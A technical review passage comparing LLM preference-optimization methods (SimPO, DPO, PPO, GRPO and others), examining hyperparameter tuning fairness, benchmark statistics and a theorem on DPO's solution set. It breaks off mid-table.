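Meng and colleagues tuned every method they compared, which many papers do not. They tried four learning rates for each method, three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. If they tried every combination, DPO had 12 attempts and SimPO had 48. The extra attempts alone probably gave SimPO little advantage. If all settings were equally good and scores differed only by the benchmark's sampling error of about 1.2 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.7 points on average. DPO's narrow search range is a bigger concern, because it stopped at $\beta = 0.1$ and would have missed any better value above that.

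Averaging log-probabilities over tokens may explain much of SimPO's lead over DPO on some data. When Meng and colleagues made only this change to DPO and kept the reference model, its score on the Mistral base model rose from 15.1 to 21.0, nearly matching SimPO's 21.5. On Mistral instruct, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8 to 21.7. They note that preferred answers were clearly longer than rejected ones in the base model's dataset but about the same length in the instruct model's.

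The learning rate had a large effect on Llama 3 instruct. After users complained that the released SimPO model was worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower learning rates. In the table, GSM8K measures mathematics and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| SimPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
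| $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The released SimPO model scored 53.7 on chat but lost 21 points in mathematics. At half the learning rate, its mathematics score barely fell, but its chat score was 3.6 points below DPO's 48.2 on the same data. DPO also reduced mathematics performance. On a version of GSM8K that includes worked examples in the prompt, DPO lowered the score from 68.7 to 54.5, and SimPO lowered it to 55.7. Since results at lower learning rates were reported only for SimPO, it is unclear which method gives the better chat model for the same loss in mathematics. On Gemma 2, the learning rate hardly mattered.

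Meng and colleagues also tried SimPO with an added fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses. The added loss raised the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4.

### A survey's claim that SimPO consistently wins

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that SimPO "consistently outperforms DPO" and recommend it as the default for most practitioners, citing only the SimPO paper. Their results table for Llama 3 8B gives AlpacaEval 2 scores of 25.1 for DPO and 31.5 for SimPO. These figures match neither pair of Llama 3 8B scores in the SimPO paper, including the pair obtained with better labels. The survey's table also shows both methods slightly improving GSM8K scores, while the SimPO paper reports large drops for Llama 3 under both. For Gemma 2, the survey lists SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score of 72.4 but omits DPO's 67.8,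 so readers can't see how much SimPO improved on DPO.

The claim fairly summarizes the AlpacaEval 2 results in the original paper. The Arena-Hard results support it less strongly, and it does not cover later comparisons by other groups.

### Comparisons by other groups

*A Practical Analysis* tuned DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO, and recommends SimPO as the best starting point because its scores depended less on the settings and its answers were shorter. Length-normalized DPO usually came second. Other groups had more trouble with SimPO. *Dr. SoW* (2024) reports unstable training with SimPO and searches for a new learning rate and $\beta$ on every dataset.

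The Tülu project found the opposite ranking. Its two SimPO runs used settings from the range that Meng and colleagues had used, and they scored 51.8 and 52.9, below the SFT model's 55.7. Length-normalized DPO reached 57.3, but that was the best of six runs, four of which also failed to beat the SFT model. Two runs are too few for a fair test of SimPO's best performance, but they do show that settings that worked in one project can make a model worse in another.

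*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested SimPO more thoroughly, trying four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and two dataset sizes, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The best SimPO model averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks, 5.2 points above the SFT model but one point below DPO's 63.4. DPO was the paper's main method, so it may have had more tuning. The result suggests that SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 does not carry over to a broader average, but it does not contradict that lead, because most of the 11 benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, coding or following instructions.

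Baselines in other papers are often much less careful. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) sets $\beta$ to 0.01 for every method and gives SimPO a margin of 10. With these values, the preferred response's average per-token log-probability would have to exceed the rejected one's by 1,000 before the pair's weight fell to one half. No usable policy could do that, so every pair keeps a weight of almost exactly 1 throughout training and the margin serves no purpose. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses recommended values for both methods, which is safer but does not show how well either would perform if tuned on the paper's own data.

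Good values are also hard to choose. Meng and colleagues first suggested a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 for SimPO and later used 10, *A Practical Analysis* recommends 1 to 1.5, and *Dr. SoW* searched between 10 and 18. *RePO* (2025) found that raising $\beta$ improved SimPO until the gains levelled off. To avoid this problem, *SimPER* (2025) removes the hyperparameters from the loss, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a single value calculated from the data.

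*Pre-DPO* tuned the two methods more evenly. It tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO, from 0.005 to 1, and the same twelve combinations for SimPO that Meng and colleagues had used. It then tried four more learning rates with the two best settings for each method. DPO therefore got about 15 runs and SimPO about 20, and the largest $\beta$ tried for DPO was ten times the largest in the SimPO paper.

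## What changed when PPO was retuned against DPO

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on three text-generation tasks with almost no tuning. In 2024, Xu and colleagues trained PPO with a different recipe and reported that it beat DPO on every dataset they tried. The two groups used different models and tasks, and they also put different amounts of work into each method.

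### The 2023 comparison

In the simplest of the three tasks, models continued the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure exactly how well each method optimized the RLHF objective. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to rank them, producing six preference pairs per opening. They trained 22 models with constraints of different strengths and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

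DPO also beat PPO when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. This is evidence about the PPO runs more than about PPO's objective. No policy can earn more reward than the optimal policy $\pi^*$ at the same KL divergence, and a PPO run that optimized the classifier's scores perfectly would reach $\pi^*$. DPO's policies earned more reward than PPO's at the same KL divergence, so the PPO runs must have stopped short of the optimum. This was true even of the version with normalized rewards and extra tuning, which used batches of 1,024 responses, so small batches do not explain the shortfall.

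The DPO paper offers an explanation based on the critic. When the RLHF objective is written using DPO's implicit reward, it subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from every reward. This term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not change which policy is best, but leaving it out can make the gradient very noisy. PPO can use a critic to estimate the term, but critics are hard to train. DPO avoids the problem because the term cancels within each preference pair. By this explanation, OpenAI's practice of shifting scores so that human-written summaries get zero is a rough, single-sample estimate of the same term.

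The comparison on real human preferences used summaries of Reddit posts. PPO and DPO started from the same SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, which was best for PPO, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Rafailov and colleagues had not tuned $\beta$ seriously for DPO, so they thought DPO might be able to do better than 61%.

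GPT-4's preference between DPO and PPO summaries depended on the prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues asked which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time, so PPO won. When the prompt also asked for concision, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time. People chose DPO's in 58% of 272 responses. If those responses were independent, the 95% interval is roughly 52% to 64%, which favours DPO fairly clearly. Rafailov and colleagues used the concision prompt for their main results because its results agreed better with people's choices. People liked long, repetitive summaries less than GPT-4 did.

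They also tried both models on news articles without further training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO on Pythia 2.8B with Anthropic's HH data. For PPO, they used a model that someone else had trained on the same data and published with the TRLX library's examples. They could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B. As a stand-in, they sampled 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. DPO did at least as well as this stand-in. The evidence that DPO beats PPO on human preferences therefore comes from a single PPO model, the one trained on summaries.

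### Retuning PPO one step at a time

Xu and colleagues started from DeepSpeed-Chat, a public RLHF program. They kept its value clipping and advantage estimation, gave each response one reward instead of a reward per token, and dropped an extra supervised loss. They set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. They then added three changes to a baseline with batches of 64 responses, in this order: advantage normalization, larger batches (512 responses in their standard recipe), and a reference model updated as a moving average of the policy.

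The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and for Code Llama 34B on the three difficulty levels of APPS. As in the sweep of $\beta$, the HH-RLHF score is a separate reward model's rating, and the APPS score is the share of problems solved within five attempts. The last two rows give DPO's results. In iterative DPO, the model being trained writes responses, and a reward model or a set of tests labels them to make new preference pairs.

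| Training | HH-RLHF | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
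| DPO | 0.611 | none | none | none |

On introductory APPS problems, whether PPO or DPO scores higher depends on how PPO is tuned. Baseline PPO scores less than half as high as the SFT model and 16 points below iterative DPO. With all three changes, PPO scores 10 points above iterative DPO. A group that tested only the baseline could have concluded from accurate numbers that DPO was far better at writing code. Advantage normalization alone puts PPO ahead of iterative DPO at every level of difficulty, although PPO still scores half a point below the SFT model on introductory problems.

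Retuning PPO does not change the ranking on HH-RLHF. Baseline PPO already beats both kinds of DPO, and the three changes together add only 0.012 to its score. On the same dataset, Rafailov and colleagues could not get their downloaded PPO model to beat an untrained one. The two PPO results come from different starting models and judges, but the contrast suggests that the downloaded model was a poor example of PPO.

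Xu and colleagues write that large batches brought the most significant benefit, especially on code, but their APPS scores do not support this. Advantage normalization added 20.1, 9.0 and 3.5 points at the three difficulty levels, while larger batches added 4.2, 3.2 and 2.9. The order of the steps favours advantage normalization, because it was added first, when the baseline was seriously hurting performance. Larger batches might have repaired some of the same damage if they had come first. Settling this would require runs with each change on its own.

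The baseline also used only one learning rate for the policy, twenty times Zheng and colleagues' rate. A lower rate might have done less harm without normalization. So the ablation shows how much the three changes matter only in this program at this learning rate. The table has one score for each setting, with no repeated runs.

Advantage normalization may have mattered much more for code than for chat because the rewards differ. A program on APPS earns either 10 or 0, so without normalization a batch with several successes can produce much larger advantages than a batch with none. A reward model's scores for chat answers are spread more evenly. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

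### Smaller models gained less

PPO's improvement over SFT on APPS depended heavily on model size. The table shows scores on introductory problems for the three sizes of Code Llama, using the full PPO recipe.

| Code Llama | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

At 7B, the extra work of running PPO brings no improvement over the SFT model. PPO scores slightly lower on the APPS interview problems (7.6% against 7.8%) and competition problems (2.4% against 2.8%). The published abstract's claim that PPO can "surpass other alignment methods in all cases" holds on APPS if "other alignment methods" means DPO, but not if it includes SFT.

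One likely reason is that PPO learns from the contrast between successes and failures, and a weak model rarely succeeds. The 7B model solved under 3% of competition problems even with five attempts at each. For iterative DPO, which has the same difficulty, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and labelled them with the tests. When none was correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

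That substitution may have hurt DPO on the problems where learning was most needed. In such a pair, the preferred program comes from a person and the rejected one from the model. The policy can lower the DPO loss by learning to distinguish human code from its own by features such as naming or layout, without learning what makes a program correct. Xu and colleagues stress that the test results are nearly perfect feedback, and interpret DPO's weak scores as a sign that it struggles with hard tasks. The labels were accurate, but the policy could still have learned differences in style instead of correctness.

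### CodeContest

CodeContest is a harder set of competition problems. For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the tests printed in the problem statement, and submitted ten to the hidden tests. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the ten passes. The other systems in the table are AlphaCode (DeepMind's 2022 model for competitive programming) and versions of Code Llama 34B trained in different ways.

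| System | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B, with clustering | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| Code Llama 34B, DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Code Llama 34B, iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Code Llama 34B, PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

PPO set its record on this benchmark's test problems, but AlphaCode with clustering (a method of choosing which programs to submit) still scored higher on the validation problems. The comparison is also uneven in both directions, since AlphaCode was an older and larger model and wrote in Python and C++, while Code Llama used only Python.

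The PPO ablation on CodeContest counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ programs passes the hidden tests.

| Training | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 5.1% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

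Baseline PPO beats SFT when the benchmark allows 10 or 100 attempts, but loses to it with 1,000. PPO probably concentrated the model's probability on fewer kinds of program, which made the typical attempt better but a thousand attempts less varied.

These ablation scores probably come from the validation problems. In the ablation, the full recipe solved 21.4% of problems when any of 1,000 programs could count. Submitting only ten of those programs could not have solved more, yet the test score from ten submissions was 22.4%. The validation set has 117 problems, so each is worth about 0.9 points, and the drop from 6.8% to 5.1% with larger batches would be a difference of two problems. Xu and colleagues also chose their PPO checkpoints by validation score, which would make the ablation scores somewhat optimistic.

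DPO's score of zero on CodeContest is the most extreme result in the paper. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, but after one epoch of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it wrote many meaningless fragments of code and solved none. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint might have limited the damage. The result shows that DPO can fail badly with published default settings on data that the model did not write, but it does not measure how well DPO could do on this benchmark.

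### The theorem about solutions

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a flaw that no tuning can remove. Let $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ be the set of policies that exactly maximize the RLHF objective for some reward model that best fits the preference data. Let $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$ be the set of policies that minimize the DPO loss on the same data. Their theorem states that $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$, which would mean that DPO can end at any policy that RLHF can, and also at some that RLHF cannot.

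The proof that RLHF's solutions all minimize the DPO loss uses a policy's implicit reward, $f(\pi) = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO loss of $\pi$ equals the reward model's loss at $f(\pi)$, so the lowest DPO loss cannot be below the lowest reward model loss. If $r^*$ is a best-fitting reward, the implicit reward of its optimal policy is $r^*$ minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, a term that is constant for each prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the policy's DPO loss equals the loss of $r^*$. The two minimum losses are therefore equal, and every RLHF solution reaches the DPO minimum.

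Xu and colleagues show that DPO has solutions that RLHF lacks, using a three-response example that Zeng and colleagues reproduce. The data contain a preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$, and the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of zero. One DPO solution gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ a probability of 0.9. RLHF cannot produce this solution because the KL penalty for giving $y_3$ any probability is infinite.

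The example depends on that zero. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so apart from rounding every response has some probability under the reference model. The difference between the two sets then disappears. Suppose $\pi$ minimizes the DPO loss and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is positive everywhere. Then $f(\pi)$ is a best-fitting reward, and the policy that is optimal for it is

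$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{f(\pi)(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x),$$

since the probabilities in $\pi$ already add up to 1 and so $Z(x) = 1$. Every DPO solution is therefore also an RLHF solution for some best-fitting reward. Rafailov and colleagues had proved essentially this a year earlier, and they state the assumption that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The three-response example violates it.

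If the reference model's probabilities are changed to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy with 0.1 on $y_1$ and 0.9 on $y_3$ is the exact RLHF solution for any reward model that scores $y_3$ about 0.61 higher than $y_1$ and scores $y_2$ far below both. The preference data do not include $y_3$, so they do not rule out such a score. A gap of 0.61 is less than half the standard deviation of the scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models, and an error of that size would not be surprising on a response unlike the training data. PPO and DPO can both put too much probability on responses that the preference data do not cover.

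### Which solution training reaches

The theorem concerns which solutions exist. DPO training starts from a particular model and takes a limited number of steps, so its result depends on the training path as well as on which solutions exist.

In the three-response example, gradient descent from the reference model leads to the right policy. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so training raises the first, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the score of $y_3$ unchanged. If $y_3$ starts at zero probability, it stays there, and if it starts at 0.01, its probability shrinks as the score of $y_1$ grows. In both cases the policy moves towards giving $y_1$ all the probability, the same result as RLHF. The policy with 0.9 on $y_3$ minimizes the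 loss, but training never reaches it.

A response that the preference data doesn't cover can still gain probability for a while. If the starting model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, lowering the probability of the rejected response frees a lot of probability at first, and $y_3$ rises to 0.15 before it falls. Stopping training at that point would make the model more likely to write a response that nobody had evaluated.

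In a real network, responses share weights, so changing the probability of one affects the others. Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on eight made-up prompts with eight possible responses each, where the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting those scores. This supports their claim that DPO is more likely to favor responses the preference data doesn't cover, although the evidence comes from a single toy problem.

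Their experiment on starting models gives stronger evidence. They trained Code Llama 13B on APPS with two reference models, the original pretrained model and an SFT version whose output is closer to the preference data.

| Reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

Without SFT, DPO collapsed but PPO lost little. This fits how the two methods are trained. PPO trains on programs the current policy writes, whereas DPO in this setting learns from pairs that may look nothing like the model's output, and it can lower its loss without improving that output. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues advise DPO users to fine-tune on the preferred responses first and to keep generating and labelling new responses.

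Gaps in the data also hurt PPO, though less than DPO. When Xu and colleagues used only the basic helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602, which erased about 62% of its gain over the SFT model's 0.532. DPO's score fell to 0.544, which erased about 86% of its gain.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) later examined a related family of methods, which train directly for win rate. These methods did worse than their theory predicted, and here too, difficulties in optimization affected performance much more than the design differences between them. The study does not retest the theorem on PPO and DPO, but it is a reason to be cautious about predicting training results from a proof about minimizers.

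### How much tuning each method received

Xu and colleagues gave PPO far more attention than DPO. The table summarizes what they report.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Passes through the data, chat | 2 | 5 |
| Passes through the data, code | 1 | 16 |
| $\beta$ in the main results | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Varied for the main results | batch size | advantage normalization, batch size, reference model |
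| Choice of checkpoint | not described | best score on validation data |

The separate sweep of $\beta$ covered both methods and changed DPO's scores little. The largest gap in the search is DPO's learning rate, which was left at $10^{-6}$. That value, like the $\beta$ of 0.1, is the default that Rafailov and colleagues published for their experiments with GPT-J and Pythia 2.8B. It may not suit Llama 2 7B, and is even less certain to suit Code Llama 34B trained on long programs.

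Choosing the best PPO checkpoint could matter as much. Park and colleagues and the Tülu project both found that DPO can reach its best score early and then get worse. Xu and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs on chat data but cut it to one on code because performance was getting worse, which suggests that the best checkpoint may have come before the end of the first epoch. They trained PPO for up to 16 epochs and could discard every checkpoint after the best one.

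PPO also received more feedback on code. It wrote new programs and got new test results on every pass, while the description of iterative DPO on APPS mentions five sampled programs per problem. More feedback is an advantage of on-policy training when tests take little compute to run, but it means that the 10-point gap on introductory problems mixes the effects of the algorithm and the extra test results.

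The results are good evidence that PPO can do much better than its untuned versions, but weaker evidence about DPO's limits, because DPO never had a comparable tuning search. Even with one, DPO might not have caught up. On CodeContest it would have needed to rise from 0% to above 22%. On APPS, iterative DPO did not beat SFT at any of the three model sizes, and on HH-RLHF, DPO stayed behind PPO at every value of $\beta$ in the sweep.

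The 2023 comparison had the same weakness in reverse, with PPO as the disadvantaged method. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model from a public library's examples, and when it did not work, they used best-of-128 sampling instead. They did tune PPO on the sentiment task, but its results still fell short of what its objective allows.

### One hundred prompts

Reward model scores can overstate PPO's performance, because PPO trains against a reward model and the model used for scoring may share some of its errors, such as favoring long answers. Xu and colleagues therefore also used GPT-4 to compare PPO and DPO answers to 100 randomly chosen HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two judgments disagreed. PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties.

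If GPT-4 had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about 19% of the time (sign test, ties dropped, p ≈ 0.19). By the usual 0.05 threshold, the comparison does not show that GPT-4 prefers either model. The same proportions on 250 prompts would have given p ≈ 0.03, so the comparison was too small to detect a difference of this size reliably. Against iterative DPO, the result was 36 wins to 28, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time.

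The difference between PPO and DPO is even smaller when their answers are compared with other answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 57% of the time and DPO's 55% of the time. Against the SFT model's answers, the figures were 58% for PPO and 53% for DPO.

Human judges also favored PPO, preferring it in 45% of comparisons and DPO in 29%, with 26% ties. Four people rated each pair. If this test also used 100 prompts, p is about 0.08. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed 60% of the time, while two judges who picked at random in these proportions would agree about 35% of the time, so GPT-4's verdicts are an informative but noisy measure of human preferences. The human judgments, GPT-4's verdicts and the reward scores all favor PPO, so a real advantage on chat is plausible, though its size is uncertain.

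In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues reprint the table with the 42, 28 and 30 as evidence that DPO can do worse than RLHF in practice, but they leave out the number of prompts. They also repeat the theorem and the three-response example, and conclude from them that DPO should not be used when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. They write that reinforcement learning appears to be "a necessary step in the post-training pipeline". Xu and colleagues' results on code, where PPO's lead is large and grows with model size, support that view better than the table does. The table records one comparison between two versions of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on 100 prompts, with DPO's learning rate left at its default.

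## Comparisons on matched data and shared code

Later studies removed some of the differences between the 2023 and 2024 comparisons of PPO and DPO by training every method from the same model on the same data. One of these studies also used the same program for every method.

### The same model and the same preference pairs

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with PPO and with DPO on each of five preference datasets. Across 11 benchmarks, which cover skills such as coding and truthfulness, PPO had the higher average score with all five training datasets. Its lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points and was 0.7 on average. PPO did better than DPO in coding but scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

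The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 on the worst preference dataset to 61.0 on the best, a range more than 13 times PPO's mean lead. A group that trained PPO on a poor dataset and DPO on a good one could find DPO ahead by eight points, even if PPO were slightly better on each dataset. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 public datasets and got the best results from varied, synthetic pairs with separate ratings for several aspects of each response. The quality of the preference judgments mattered more than the quality of the responses.

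Ivison and colleagues also tuned $\beta$. PPO needs this tuning because the spread of the reward model's scores changes with the dataset, but tuning can create a small lead by chance. If the average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of four runs is on average about 0.5 points above a typical one, which would account for most of a 0.7-point lead.

Even when PPO and DPO start with the same data, PPO trains on extra responses, which the policy writes and the reward model scores. In Xu and colleagues' chat experiment, training DPO on newly written and labelled responses closed about 63% of its gap to PPO. Some of PPO's lead in matched comparisons may therefore come from the extra responses rather than the PPO objective.

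### Seventeen algorithms with equal search budgets

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared many more methods, using over 3,500 training runs on Gemma models with 2 billion weights. The abstract mentions 17 algorithms, the introduction lists 16 and the table of win rates has 18 rows. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and HH dialogue, both with a learned reward model. The summarization task was also run with a formula that rewarded word overlap with the human summary and penalized length.

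Every algorithm got the same search budget of three learning rates, three strengths of the KL penalty, and up to three values of one setting specific to the algorithm. A larger Gemma model with 7 billion weights compared the best version of each algorithm with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows how often the larger model chose the algorithm's version over the SFT model. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and best-of-N cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several sampled responses.

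| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO scored 11 points below DPO on summaries and 10 points below it on dialogue, and each gap is a little over two standard errors. The abstract lists IPO and best-of-N cloning among the consistently best methods, but IPO barely beat the SFT model on dialogue.

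Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a method that always beat the SFT model would have a measured win rate of 70%, and every gap in win rate would appear at 40% of its true size. GRPO's 75% on summaries exceeds that limit, so chance or a systematic preference of the judge must have raised it.

The DPO in this benchmark is an online version that collects new preferences during training, so it has the same supply of new responses as PPO. We can therefore infer little about the usual offline DPO from its lead over PPO. The result also depends on the search over PPO settings, which varied only the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature. It did not vary advantage normalization or batch size, which made large differences in Xu and colleagues' code experiments. For summaries, PPO did best at a temperature of 2, the highest value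 in the search, so a higher one might have done better.

The learning rates have a similar problem at the low end of the search. Of the 48 best configurations that Spangher and colleagues list, 33 use $10^{-7}$, the lowest rate searched, so a method that works best below that rate would look worse than it is. Nine more use $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is not one of the three rates they say they searched. They acknowledge that tuning a single algorithm thoroughly might give better results than their broad survey, and that some policies earned high rewards with degenerate text. One policy answered a request for a summary by repeating a fragment of a word.

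### Fifty-one algorithms in one framework

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint from March, also holds the code constant. It introduces oxRL, a framework in which 51 algorithms share the same model loading, data handling, optimizer and evaluation. The paper reports about 240 runs. Its main comparison covers eight algorithms, excluding PPO, on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of up to four sizes.

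The models trained on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's correct solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of responses the models had written. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 test problems that each model solved. The GRPO row is the version that computes the loss for each token, and CISPO is a GRPO variant with a different clip. The 7B models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

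| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | not run | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| GRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | not run | not run |
| CISPO | 0.15 | 5.23 | not run | not run |

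SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods at 1.5B and the best at 7B. Li concludes that rankings from small models do not predict rankings at larger sizes. GRPO led at 1.5B, 8.9 points above DPO, but took about six times as long to train as SFT.

In a second experiment, Li trained 1.5B-parameter models with 20 variants of DPO, using five seeds for each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li takes this as evidence that changing the loss function is the least useful way to improve a model.

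The test behind that claim was very strict. Because Li compared 19 variants with DPO, the usual 0.05 threshold was divided by 19, which gives about 0.0026. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.89% against DPO's 49.76% but failed the test with a p-value of 0.013. DPO's scores varied so much between runs that a variant as consistent as ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect one-point differences 80% of the time, but the failure of ORPO's four-point lead contradicts this. The experiment therefore does not rule out useful gains of three or four points.

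The ranking on other tasks is also uncertain. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the five methods that Li compared at 1.5B scored between 26.50% and 27.04%. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. These differences are too small to establish any order, although Li describes the order as inverted relative to GSM8K.

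### Shared code with unequal tuning

Using the same framework for every method removes implementation differences, but it does not give each method settings that suit it. Li used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method from SFT to GRPO, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Practitioners usually use a much higher rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Too low a rate could explain why SFT added only 0.6 points at 7B, but the 7B model already solved three quarters of the problems, so it also had less to learn from the solutions.

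The settings for SimPO are harder to defend. Li writes that the 20 variants used each method's published defaults, but the paper lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues used a $\beta$ from 2 to 10. Li's values put the threshold $\gamma/\beta$ at 5, so the preferred response's tokens would typically have to be about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's before a pair's weight fell to one half. In practice the weight starts at 0.62 and hardly changes. SimPO therefore keeps widening the gap between responses that the model already ranks correctly, which may be why it did so badly at 1.5B.

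*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* found that DPO and SimPO perform similarly at their best settings but respond very differently to moving away from them, so a comparison at one shared setting can favor either method.

At 0.5B, CISPO scored 0.15%, or two correct answers out of 1,319, while the model it started from scored 19.56%. The clip was active on 73% to 85% of tokens, and the program's KL estimate was not a valid number. The score reflects a failed run and is not evidence of how well CISPO can work. Some of the 20 DPO variants also trained abnormally. One of them, SPPO, scored almost three points above DPO even though its loss diverged to 84.

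The comparison between sizes also confounds size with training method, because the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models in the main table were trained with full fine-tuning and the 7B models only with LoRA. Li trained the 3B model both ways and got nearly the same scores, but did not have the hardware for full fine-tuning at 7B. The 3B result makes LoRA a less likely cause of the reversal, but scores at 3B depend mostly on whether the models wrote their answers in the expected format.

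### Two ways to read an answer

GSM8K scoring programs look for the final number in a model's response. Strict matching accepts the answer only in a prescribed format, while flexible extraction generally takes the last number in the response. The 3B starting model scores 10.69% with strict matching and 62.93% with flexible extraction. The table gives both scores for the original runs.

| Model | Strict | Flexible |
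|---|---|---|
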